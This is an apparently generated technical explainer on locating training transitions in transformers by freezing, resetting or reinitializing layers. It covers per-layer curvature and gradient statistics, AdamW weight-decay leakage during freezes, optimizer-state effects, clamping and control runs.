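# Testing where a training transition happens by freezing, resetting or reinitializing transformer layers

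## Training transitions and the statistics that point to a layer

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of similar layers, and almost all current language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The model's error, averaged over everything it learns, mostly falls smoothly, but some abilities appear abruptly. Here, a *transition* is a short stretch of training in which an error measure, an accuracy or an internal mechanism changes abruptly.

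Researchers who observe a transition often want to know where in the network it happens. One approach is to compute a statistic for each layer, such as the size of its gradient or the curvature of the error surface, and pick out the layer whose value stands out around the transition, called the *flagged layer*. A *localization claim* is the further claim that the transition depends on changes in that layer. An experimenter can test it by interfering with the layer during training and observing how the transition changes. No known study uses curvature to flag a layer, freezes that layer, and then determines whether the transition depends on it, so the evidence comes from experiments that each test one part of this sequence.

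### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors up the stack. Each layer adds to these vectors and does not replace them, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

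$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention module contains several *heads* that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each position gives to the others, and the value and output matrices determine what content the head takes from those positions and adds to the stream. Since every layer takes its input from the same running sum, a change in one layer alters the input of every layer above it.

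The *loss* measures how bad the model's predictions are as a single number. For language models it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, measured in nats. The *gradient* lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a training step moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries show how quickly the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes, so it describes how sharply the loss surface curves around the current weights.

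### Two standard transitions

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" stores the fact that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" recurs, the induction head in a later layer matches it to this stored information, attends mostly to "Lovelace" and copies it.

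Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They scored each head for prefix matching, which is how strongly it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also measured how much the models gain from long context, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gain rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump there. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the previous-token information, showed neither the heads nor the bump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a smaller task, recalling the label that came with an item. It measures a head's "induction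 strength" as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one.

*Grokking* is generalization that occurs long after a model has fitted its training set. The usual demonstration is modular arithmetic. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible input pairs for training and the other half for testing. Such a model first memorizes the training pairs and fails on the others, and its test accuracy rises only much later. The delay depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In Verma's runs, the delay fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

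Accuracy can jump without an abrupt change inside the network. Barez and colleagues survey work reporting that the circuit that solves modular addition with trigonometric identities grows gradually during the long plateau. Accuracy jumps once that circuit dominates and the memorizing parts disappear. The survey reports something similar for induction in controlled settings, where many heads acquire the behaviour gradually and their combined effect produces the sharp drop in loss. An experimenter who measures layers only at the jump may therefore miss the gradual changes that led to it.

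### Statistics for a single layer

Let $\theta_\ell$ stand for the weights of layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the loss. The simplest statistic is the **gradient norm**

$$g_\ell = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L \rVert_2,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. It costs almost nothing, because training computes the gradient anyway.

**Block curvature** summarizes the part of the Hessian that concerns one layer's weights, $H_\ell = \partial^2 L / \partial \theta_\ell^2$. Two summaries are common:

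$$\lambda_{\max}(H_\ell) = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} v^\top H_\ell v, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(H_\ell) = \sum_i \lambda_i$$

The largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction. The trace sums the curvature over all directions, so a few sharply curved directions can give the same total as many gently curved ones, and negative curvature cancels positive curvature.

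The block $H_\ell$ is too big to store in full for a large model. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has a Hessian with about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. But software can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without storing the Hessian. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H_\ell$ and rescaling it until it settles on the dominant direction. Hutchinson's method uses the same kind of product to estimate the trace. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) uses both methods on an image classifier.

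Hutchinson's method draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, computes $v^\top H v$ and averages over many draws. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives the short proof. Since $\mathbb{E}(vv^\top)$ is the identity matrix $I$,

$$\mathbb{E}(v^\top H v) = \mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\mathbb{E}(vv^\top)\big) = \mathrm{tr}(H).$$

For a Hessian $H$ with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, $v^\top H v$ is 7 when $v = (1, 1)$ and 3 when $v = (1, -1)$. Their average is 5, which is the trace of $H$.

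A layer's curvature block leaves out the terms that link its weights to those of other layers, and these terms are not always small. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes a dense pattern of them between distant layers at random initialization, which training tends to simplify towards separate blocks. The block is therefore a rougher summary of curvature early in training than later.

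The **effective rank** measures how many directions a layer's gradient occupies. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ be the singular values of $G$, which are its strengths along perpendicular directions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, use the definition

$$\mathrm{erank}(G) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

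*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which applies the same formula to weights, states that effective rank ranges from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, to the smaller dimension of the matrix, when all singular values are equal. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.75. Multiplying the whole gradient by ten multiplies its norm by ten but doesn't change its effective rank, so the two statistics can point to different layers. *Spectral Lens* (2026) shows that the query, value, attention-output and MLP-output matrices of one layer differ in how concentrated their spectra are. Anyone who reports "the effective rank of layer 11" therefore has to specify which matrix they measured or how they combined the values.

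The **refined local learning coefficient** comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same output. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it for single parts of a network. Hold all weights outside one head constant, let the head's own weights vary near their current values, and call $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ the volume of settings that change the loss by less than $\epsilon$. The coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks when $\epsilon$ halves:

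$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

For a head with one weight $v$, the coefficient is 1/2 if the loss rises as $v^2$, 1/4 if it rises as $v^4$, and 0 if the weight has no effect. In the last two cases, the second derivative at $v = 0$ is zero, so the Hessian trace is the same even though the coefficients differ. A higher coefficient means that the head's weights must be specified more precisely to keep the loss low.

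In practice Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They perturb the head's weights with noisy gradient steps that stay near the current values $w^*$, and compute

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}(\ell_n(w)) - \ell_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss constrains the perturbations. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which is unlikely in mid-training, and the true value for a transformer is unknown. Wang and colleagues accordingly put more trust in the order of the heads than in the numbers. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs they found that heads with similar functions had similar curves over training. The Hessian trace of the same heads, from 50 random vectors and 100 data samples, separated some of the groups but was less stable. For one induction head they could not tell whether a second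 peak was a real event or an artefact of the estimate.

### An invented example of a flag

Suppose someone trains a three-layer transformer, saves four checkpoints and estimates the Hessian trace of each layer. The loss drops sharply between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

| | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Trace, layer 1 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
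| Trace, layer 2 | 30 | 33 | 120 | 60 |
| Trace, layer 3 | 200 | 210 | 230 | 220 |

During the drop, the trace of layer 2 grows by a factor of about 3.6, while those of layers 1 and 3 grow by a factor of about 1.1. Comparing each layer with its own past therefore identifies layer 2, but choosing the layer with the highest trace identifies layer 3, which also had the highest trace at step 1,000, when no transition was under way. Because the choice of rule affects which layer is identified, it should be made before looking at the result.

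### Why a flag is only a correlation

A network with one weight per layer can show how a layer can stand out without being where the transition happens. The first layer multiplies the input by $a$, and the second multiplies the result by $b$. When the input and target are both 1, the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. The gradients are $(ab-1)\,b$ for the first layer and $(ab-1)\,a$ for the second, and the block curvatures are $b^2$ and $a^2$.

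One problem is that a layer's gradient depends partly on its position. The gradient of the first layer contains the factor $b$ because the error signal passes back through the second layer. In a deep network, the signal reaches each layer through all the layers above it, so a layer near the loss can have a larger gradient just because of its position. The residual stream reduces this effect by giving the signal a direct path, but does not remove it. Li and colleagues found that, for a given model, gradient statistics varied across layers in almost the same pattern whether the training data were good or bad. They did not test the effect of position itself, but their result suggests that much of the difference between layers is a stable property of the model.

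Parameter scale also affects curvature. In the two-weight example, both curvatures equal 1 when $a = b = 1$. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the curvatures are 0.01 and 100. An attention head can be rescaled in the same way, since multiplying its value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves its output unchanged. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) shows that in a network with a hidden layer, larger output weights raise an upper bound on the top Hessian eigenvalue. This is weaker evidence than the two-weight example, because the bound can rise without the eigenvalue changing.

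The hardest case to rule out is a layer whose statistics change in response to a change elsewhere in the network. If $a$ grows from 1 to 3 while $b$ stays at 1, the curvature of the second layer rises from 1 to 9, although its weight has not moved. In transformers, *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) links a layer's training spikes to the spectrum of its input vectors, which the layers below produce. The same problem can arise with the induction circuit. Once the previous-token head starts to supply useful information, changes to the matching head above it can lower the loss, and that head's statistics may jump in response. Layer 2 in the table could be such a case.

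Timing alone does not show that one change causes another. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads and better use of context might share a hidden cause, such as the model learning to combine layers at all. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) found that a curvature measure began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. But the same measure grew 30- to 50-fold on arithmetic operations that the model never learned to generalize, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that boosting curvature did not speed up grokking. Different statistics may also disagree on when a change happens. Over 11 checkpoints, Verma found a correlation of 0.46 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.82) between the local learning coefficient and an easily computed measure of how much attention heads differ.

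### Interventions during training

Much of the causal evidence about transformer components comes from *ablation*, which removes a head or replaces its output while the model's weights stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads more than 50,000 times and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from long context disappeared without the induction heads. Barez and colleagues point out that such a result shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Repeating the ablation at many checkpoints shows which heads the model relies on at each stage of training, but it does not change the training run itself. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* did this and found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but no longer did so towards the end.

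Olsson and colleagues intervened in the training run by altering the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which meant the model didn't have to learn the previous-token step. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This intervention tests what the mechanism requires, but a claim that the transition happens in a particular layer calls for an intervention on that layer's weights: *freezing* them at constant values while the layer goes on computing, *resetting* them to an earlier checkpoint of the same run, or *reinitializing* them with a fresh random draw.

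The transition can then go ahead unchanged, or it can fail, change its timing or relocate. It fails if it does not occur within the training time allowed. Its timing changes if it comes earlier or later than in an otherwise identical run. It relocates if it still happens but its mechanism forms in a different layer or head, and its timing can change as well. The loss curve is often enough to detect a failure or a delay, but detecting relocation also requires examining the other heads, for example by scoring each of them for prefix matching after the transition.

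## How to freeze, reset or reinitialize part of a transformer

Each of these interventions starts from a saved checkpoint of an ordinary run. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must contain the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. Continuing the run exactly also requires the position in the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator.

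### The three procedures

Let $S$ be the chosen part, $\theta_S$ its weights and $s$ the step at which the intervention starts. To freeze $S$ until step $e$:

1. Load the checkpoint from step $s$, including the optimizer state.
2. At every step up to $e$, run the whole model and compute gradients as usual, but update only the weights outside $S$.
3. At step $e$, let the optimizer update $\theta_S$ again, with either the averages saved at step $s$ or fresh ones. A freeze that lasts until the end of training doesn't need this step.

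To reset $S$ to its state at an earlier step $r$:

1. Load the checkpoint from step $s$.
2. Overwrite $\theta_S$ with the weights from step $r$ and leave all other weights alone.
3. Replace the optimizer's averages for $S$ with those from step $r$, or clear them. The averages from step $s$ describe gradients at weights that $S$ no longer has.
4. Continue training the whole model.

To reinitialize $S$:

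1. Load the checkpoint from step $s$.
2. Draw new values for $\theta_S$ from the distribution that supplied the initial weights, including any scaling by depth.
3. Clear the optimizer's averages for $S$.
4. Continue training the whole model, and repeat the experiment with several draws.

A *complement freeze* freezes everything except the flagged part. It tests whether changes in that part are enough to produce the transition, while freezing the part itself tests whether they are necessary. Experiments that reset layers in trained networks use the same copying step, but a test of a transition has to continue training afterwards.

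The experimenter usually learns which layer to intervene on only after the transition, and so must rerun the same stretch of training from a checkpoint saved before it. How much earlier that checkpoint needs to be depends on the transition. In modular addition, the circuit grows during the long plateau before accuracy jumps, so freezing a layer just before the jump may be too late to prevent it.

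### Selecting the weights of a single head

Software usually stores a whole layer's weights in a few arrays, which an optimizer can leave out entirely. A head shares its arrays with the other heads of its layer. The transformers in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* have vectors of length 64 and eight heads per layer. If the heads divide this width evenly, as is usual, each has eight dimensions, and the fourth head has the following weights:

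| Matrix | Full size | Part that belongs to the fourth head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 64 × 64 | columns 25 to 32 |
| Key | 64 × 64 | columns 25 to 32 |
| Value | 64 × 64 | columns 25 to 32 |
| Output | 64 × 64 | rows 25 to 32 |

Together, these strips hold 2,048 of the layer's 16,384 attention weights. In the table, a row vector multiplies each matrix from the left. PyTorch stores such matrices transposed, so rows and columns are swapped there.

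To freeze the strips, the experimenter makes a mask $M$ for each matrix, with 1 for the head's weights and 0 elsewhere. After every optimizer step, the software restores the masked entries from a saved copy:

$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_{\text{saved}} + (1 - M) \odot W_{\text{new}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

In many recent models, several heads share keys and values, which makes a single head harder to isolate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose attention layers have 32 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. Freezing the key and value weights that one head uses also freezes them for 15 other heads. The experimenter can freeze only the head's query and output weights, which leaves its keys and values free to change, or freeze the whole group of 16 heads and draw a conclusion about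 the group.

### Why zero gradients do not freeze a weight

A common shortcut is to compute all gradients and then set those of the chosen part to zero. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the weights then stay where they are. With AdamW, a standard optimizer for transformers, they can keep moving. Leaving out a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) does, one AdamW step for a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ is

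$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and the momentum $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradients and their squares, respectively. When the gradient $g$ becomes zero, $m$ decays gradually, and the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ still shrinks the weights.

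Momentum keeps moving weights briefly after their gradients become zero. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, each further step is about 0.9 times as large as the one before. These leftover steps add up to about nine times the last ordinary step, and after 44 steps they are down to 1% of that step's size. This hardly matters for a freeze of several thousand steps, but it can for a freeze of 50. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* shows a step with a zero gradient moving a single weight from −2.61 to −3.19 at a learning rate of 1.

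Weight decay does not fade. After $t$ steps with zero gradient, and leaving momentum aside, the weight is

$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, w_0.$$

At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, each step multiplies the "frozen" weight by 0.999, so it keeps about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A head's contribution to the residual stream shrinks faster, because it depends on the product of the head's value and output matrices, and both shrink. The last column of the table gives the strength of that product for an unchanged attention pattern.

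| Learning rate | Decay | Weight left after 1,000 steps | Weight left after 10,000 steps | Value-output product left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% | 14% |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 97% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 98% |

The query and key matrices shrink too, which flattens the attention pattern. If a head scores one token 4 points above another, the exponential in the attention formula gives the first token about 55 times the weight of the second. Once both matrices have shrunk to 37% of their original size, the difference in scores falls to 0.54 and the ratio of weights to 1.7. In this case the experimenter has slowly removed the head, so a failed transition would not show that the head needed to learn. Grokking experiments are especially prone to this problem because they often use strong weight decay, up to 2.0 in Verma's runs.

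Raj and colleagues encountered the leak while adding 32,000 entries for Indian languages to a model's vocabulary. They meant to train only the new entries and hold everything else fixed. Under AdamW with zeroed gradients, the old entries still drifted by about 4% in relative size over 8,000 steps. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, was 79.0% in the original model, 71.5% once the new entries were in place, and 34.0% after this training. They attribute the drop to the drift, but the drift may not explain all of it. The same run also trained the new entries, which they found can disturb a model's English output even when the rest is fixed.

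Other optimizers treat weights that never receive a gradient from the loss differently. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a paper on certifying networks that a language model writes, works out what happens to these weights. Adam without weight decay leaves them unchanged, because its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient stay at zero. If the decay is added to the gradient, Adam divides it by $\sqrt{v}$, so each weight moves toward zero by about the learning rate at each step, whatever its size. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 would reach zero after roughly 100 steps. Momentum without this rescaling can make a weight alternate in sign once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 0.0026 at a momentum setting of 0.9.

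### How libraries apply weight decay

The size of the leak depends on the software as well as the settings. PyTorch's *AdamW* multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as in the calculations above. Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, does the same. According to its documentation, the original AdamW paper scaled the decay by the schedule but not by the base learning rate. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* (2022), from the Composer training library, follows the original approach. Its default decay of 0.00001 shrinks weights by the same amount per step as PyTorch's default decay of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.001. Moving a decay of 0.1 from PyTorch to Composer without adjusting it would shrink every weight by 10% per step.

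Weight decay can still shrink layers that are frozen by zeroing their gradients. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted a 22-layer transformer to French biomedical text. They trained it to predict the next token, then returned it to its usual task of filling in masked words. To find which layers were responsible for the benefit of this detour, they froze blocks of layers by zeroing gradients. Their first phase took about 3,200 steps in Composer, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.00001. If they used Composer's optimizer as published, the frozen weights shrank by about 3%. Under PyTorch's convention, they would have shrunk by less than a thousandth of a percent.

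Touchent and de la Clergerie describe the frozen weights as unchanged. Their main contrast is that freezing layers 0 to 7 in this phase removed the benefit, while freezing layers 8 to 14 preserved it. Even a 3% leak could not easily explain this difference, because it would have affected both blocks. A leak would be harder to dismiss in an experiment that froze only one block.

The simplest remedy is to make the optimizer skip the frozen weights. In PyTorch, the optimizer still takes a step for a weight whose gradient is zero, but skips a weight that has no gradient. Switching off gradient tracking for a weight usually works, because PyTorch then computes no new gradient for it. But an old gradient can remain in memory, and some optimizers will use it, according to the forum answer. Passing only the trainable weights to the optimizer avoids this problem. In Optax, the experimenter can set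 the whole update to zero, including the decay. Optax's masking function alone isn't enough, because it passes the gradients of the excluded weights through unchanged, so those weights still move.

Skipping works only for whole arrays, so a single head needs the save-and-restore method. Raj and colleagues used this method for their vocabulary entries, which also share arrays with weights that need training, and checked that the frozen values matched the originals bit for bit. Any freezing experiment can include the same check with almost no extra work.

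### The optimizer state after an intervention

After a part is unfrozen, its first updates depend on what happened to $m$ and $v$ during the freeze. If the optimizer skipped the part, both averages keep their values from before the freeze. The old momentum then pushes the weights in the direction that reduced the loss before the freeze, by up to about nine ordinary steps in total. If the experimenter zeroed gradients instead, both averages shrank. After 1,000 frozen steps, $m$ is close to zero and $v$ has 37% of its former value. If a weight's gradient then returns at a steady, unchanged size, its updates grow to about 1.6 times their normal size before $v$ recovers.

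Clearing the averages also makes the first update larger than most. In MosaicML's code, a new optimizer state starts with the averages and step counter at zero, and the optimizer corrects for averages being too small when they start at zero. The first update then moves every weight by one full learning rate, however small its gradient. Most updates in ordinary training are smaller because gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in $m$.

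Clearing the averages while leaving the counter at a high value is worse, because the correction no longer works. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first update is about three times the learning rate, and if the gradient stays steady, the tenth is more than six times the learning rate. If these large updates damage the model, the damage could be mistaken for evidence about the layer.

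### Frozen weights and a changing function

A frozen layer's output still changes whenever its input does. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the output still triples if $b$ is frozen at 1 while $a$ grows from 1 to 3. A frozen transformer layer gives the same output for a given text only if everything below it, including the token embeddings, stays fixed too.

In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) tested how much such changes in input matter in an image classifier learning a new task. He froze the 70% of units that a score ranked as most important for the old task. When he also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, the classifier kept 57.3% accuracy on the old task. Without the cuts, freezing these units preserved less accuracy than freezing the same number of randomly chosen units. However, cutting connections changes the network, and a transformer's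 residual stream leaves paths into the frozen part open. Anyone freezing a transformer layer therefore has to either accept that its inputs will change or freeze the layers below it too.

Gradients also pass through the frozen layer. In the two-weight network, the gradient for $a$ contains the factor $b$, so the frozen value of $b$ affects how fast $a$ can learn. If $b$ is frozen at 0.1, $a$ can still fit the target by growing to 10, but under plain gradient descent the error shrinks about 100 times more slowly than with $b = 1$. If $b$ is frozen at 0, $a$ receives no gradient. What the lower layers can learn during a freeze therefore depends on the step at which the freeze starts.

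The code should let gradients pass through the frozen layer to the layers below it. Switching off gradient tracking for the layer's whole computation, rather than only for its weights, blocks them. The residual stream would still carry some gradient directly to the lower layers, so the model might train almost normally and the mistake could go unnoticed.

### Clamping activations

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses *clamping*, which holds the function of a part constant instead of its weights. Clamping overwrites chosen intermediate values with prescribed ones at every training step while gradients flow through the rest of the model. For example, it can set an induction head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 on everything else, so the model only has to learn to copy the label to the output. Under this clamp, the loss fell smoothly, without the plateau and sudden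 drop of ordinary training.

Freezing a part before the transition stops it from learning, which tests whether the transition can happen without that learning. This clamp instead supplies the finished result of that learning, to test what else the model still has to learn. It also gives information that a checkpoint analysis can miss. When the same study inserted perfect attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the copying step still appeared to develop abruptly, because its learning depended on the other steps during that run.

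Freezing a trained layer is not an equivalent way to supply its function. The same study froze the first layers of three fully trained networks and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three contained previous-token heads, but the second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same random initialization as its own. The networks stored the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn where to read it. For the same reason, a layer from a different run is not a neutral replacement in a reset, and a reinitialized layer has to relearn where its neighbours read and write.

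Clamping requires knowing what the part should compute, which cannot be learned from a curvature flag. One could instead run an older copy of the model on the same input and insert that copy's layer output, which would freeze the layer's function at an earlier state. Clamping can also prevent heads from doing useful work. When the experimenters forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely, and they suspect that some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping the entire first-layer computation made the task slightly easier, because it kept apart information that the model normally has to separate.

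### Comparisons that an intervention needs

The basic comparison is between *forked runs*, which continue from the same checkpoint with the same data order and differ only in the intervention. Some differences between them may still be noise. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained two models with the same task and data order but different random seeds, and compared their internal representations on a scale where 0% means identical structure. The two models differed by 49.7% overall, while models trained on different tasks differed by about 56.5%. The effect of the task was clear only when they compared the models layer by layer. In the lowest eight layers, it was more than nine times the noise. Anyone testing whether an intervention makes a mechanism form in a different head should therefore also run forks with different seeds and no intervention, to see how often this happens anyway.

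A *matched control* applies the same intervention to an unflagged part of similar type, size and depth. Without one, it is easy to overestimate how much the choice of weights matters, as Aguilar's fine-tuning of a language model shows. With all attention weights frozen, the model scored 0.356 on the worst of three tests of its old abilities. Also freezing 35.2% of the MLP weights, selected by a score, raised this to 0.502. Freezing the same number of MLP weights at random raised it to 0.426, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the selection. For a single flagged head, the natural controls are other heads in the same layer, preferably several. Touchent and de la Clergerie's two blocks are less closely matched, because they differ in depth and in size (eight and seven layers).

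Freezing the same part in another time window helps distinguish whether the part needs to change during the transition or needs to stay trainable in general. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the return to masked words as well as during the detour. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started freezes at several steps. For a transition, the useful windows are well before it, across it and after it, all of the same length. The learning rate should be similar in each window, or the same number of steps will allow different amounts of change.

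If a transition doesn't occur while part of the model is frozen, the model may have lost the ability to learn it. Unfreezing that part can serve as a rescue test, as in a branch that Shen and colleagues added 50 steps after their freezes. If the transition then occurs, the freeze was holding it back and had not done permanent damage. The delay between unfreezing and the transition is also informative, unless the optimizer state causes a jump of its own. If the transition still doesn't occur, the result is ambiguous, because the other layers may have settled into a solution that leaves the unfrozen part little to learn.

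Freezing also reduces how far the model's weights move in total, and lowering the learning rate might have the same effect. Aguilar checked this in the image classifier by training all weights at one twentieth of the learning rate. This run kept 32.6% accuracy on the old task, compared with 18.5% when the 40% most important units were frozen and the paths into them cut. With 70% frozen, freezing kept more accuracy than the lower learning rate did. The equivalent control in a test of a transition is an unfrozen fork with a learning rate low enough that its weights move about as far in total as those in the frozen run.

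Resetting and reinitializing need a restart control, in which the experimenter clears the same optimizer averages but leaves the weights alone. Any difference between this run and the unmodified run comes from the optimizer. The learning rate is also often low late in training, so a reinitialized layer may not have time to learn, even if the transition depends little on its old weights.

Grokking experiments need a separate control for weight decay. A proper freeze stops weight decay as well as learning in the chosen weights, and Verma's runs show that decay strongly affects how long grokking takes. A control fork can keep the part trainable but turn off its decay. If the transition shifts as much in this fork as under the freeze, the missing decay could account for the shift.

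## Three views of what a flagged layer is

Suppose a statistic flags one layer around a transition, and flags the same layer when the run is repeated. On the *necessity view*, the transition needs a change in that layer. On the *race view*, several layers could have made the change, and this one made it first. On the *signature view*, the whole network is changing, and the statistic detects this most strongly in one layer but doesn't provide a way to control the change.

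Researchers have not debated these views. Shen and colleagues argue explicitly for a race between layers, and Xu calls a curvature measure a signature of grokking, but neither work is about flagged layers. The necessity view is a reconstruction from how several authors interpret their results.

### The necessity view

The best argument for this view comes from the order of the layers. Barez and colleagues note that an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In a model with two attention layers, the previous-token head must therefore form in the first layer and the induction head in the second. If the first layer cannot learn this step, the second cannot learn it instead.

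The argument fixes only the layer order of the two heads, so it is weaker for deeper models. In a 12-layer model, 66 pairs of layers satisfy it. It also does not identify a specific head within a layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* identifies three previous-token heads in the first layer of its model, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

A transition may also need a particular type of component. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention layers with more efficient ones. The efficient layers either attend only to a window of recent tokens or are recurrent, meaning they compress the past into a fixed-size state. In trained models, limiting ordinary attention to about 2,048 tokens sharply worsened predictions that depend on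 distant text, while limiting the efficient layers in the same way made little difference. This comparison is informative only for the recurrent designs, because the windows were already no longer than 2,048 tokens. The test also shows which layers carry the ability after training, but not whether other layers could have learned it. In Shen and colleagues' small hybrid models, the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval.

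Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude from their layer-freezing experiments that the low layers had to change during the detour through next-token prediction. But copying those layers into a model trained without the detour did not transfer the benefit. On one classification task, the detour raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 32.8% to 39.9%. The model with the copied low layers scored 31.9%, and copying the middle layers gave 35.3%. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the failure to a mismatch between the copied layers and the model's other layers, which had adapted to different neighbours. The necessity view is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about where learning has to happen, rather than where the finished ability is stored.

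### The race view

On the race view, the flagged layer is the one that learned, but another layer could have learned the same thing. Shen and colleagues propose that the first layer to acquire retrieval reduces the prediction error that other layers would have learned it from. Qiao and colleagues' models show a milder form of this effect, in which attention heads that retrieve distant information formed later when the neighbouring layers had larger windows. The models could then make more predictions from nearby text alone, which left less error to push the heads towards distant text.

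The idea predates its application to layers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features in the data slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network classifies an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) applied similar reasoning to pathways through a network and found that pathways shared by more tasks learn faster and come to dominate.

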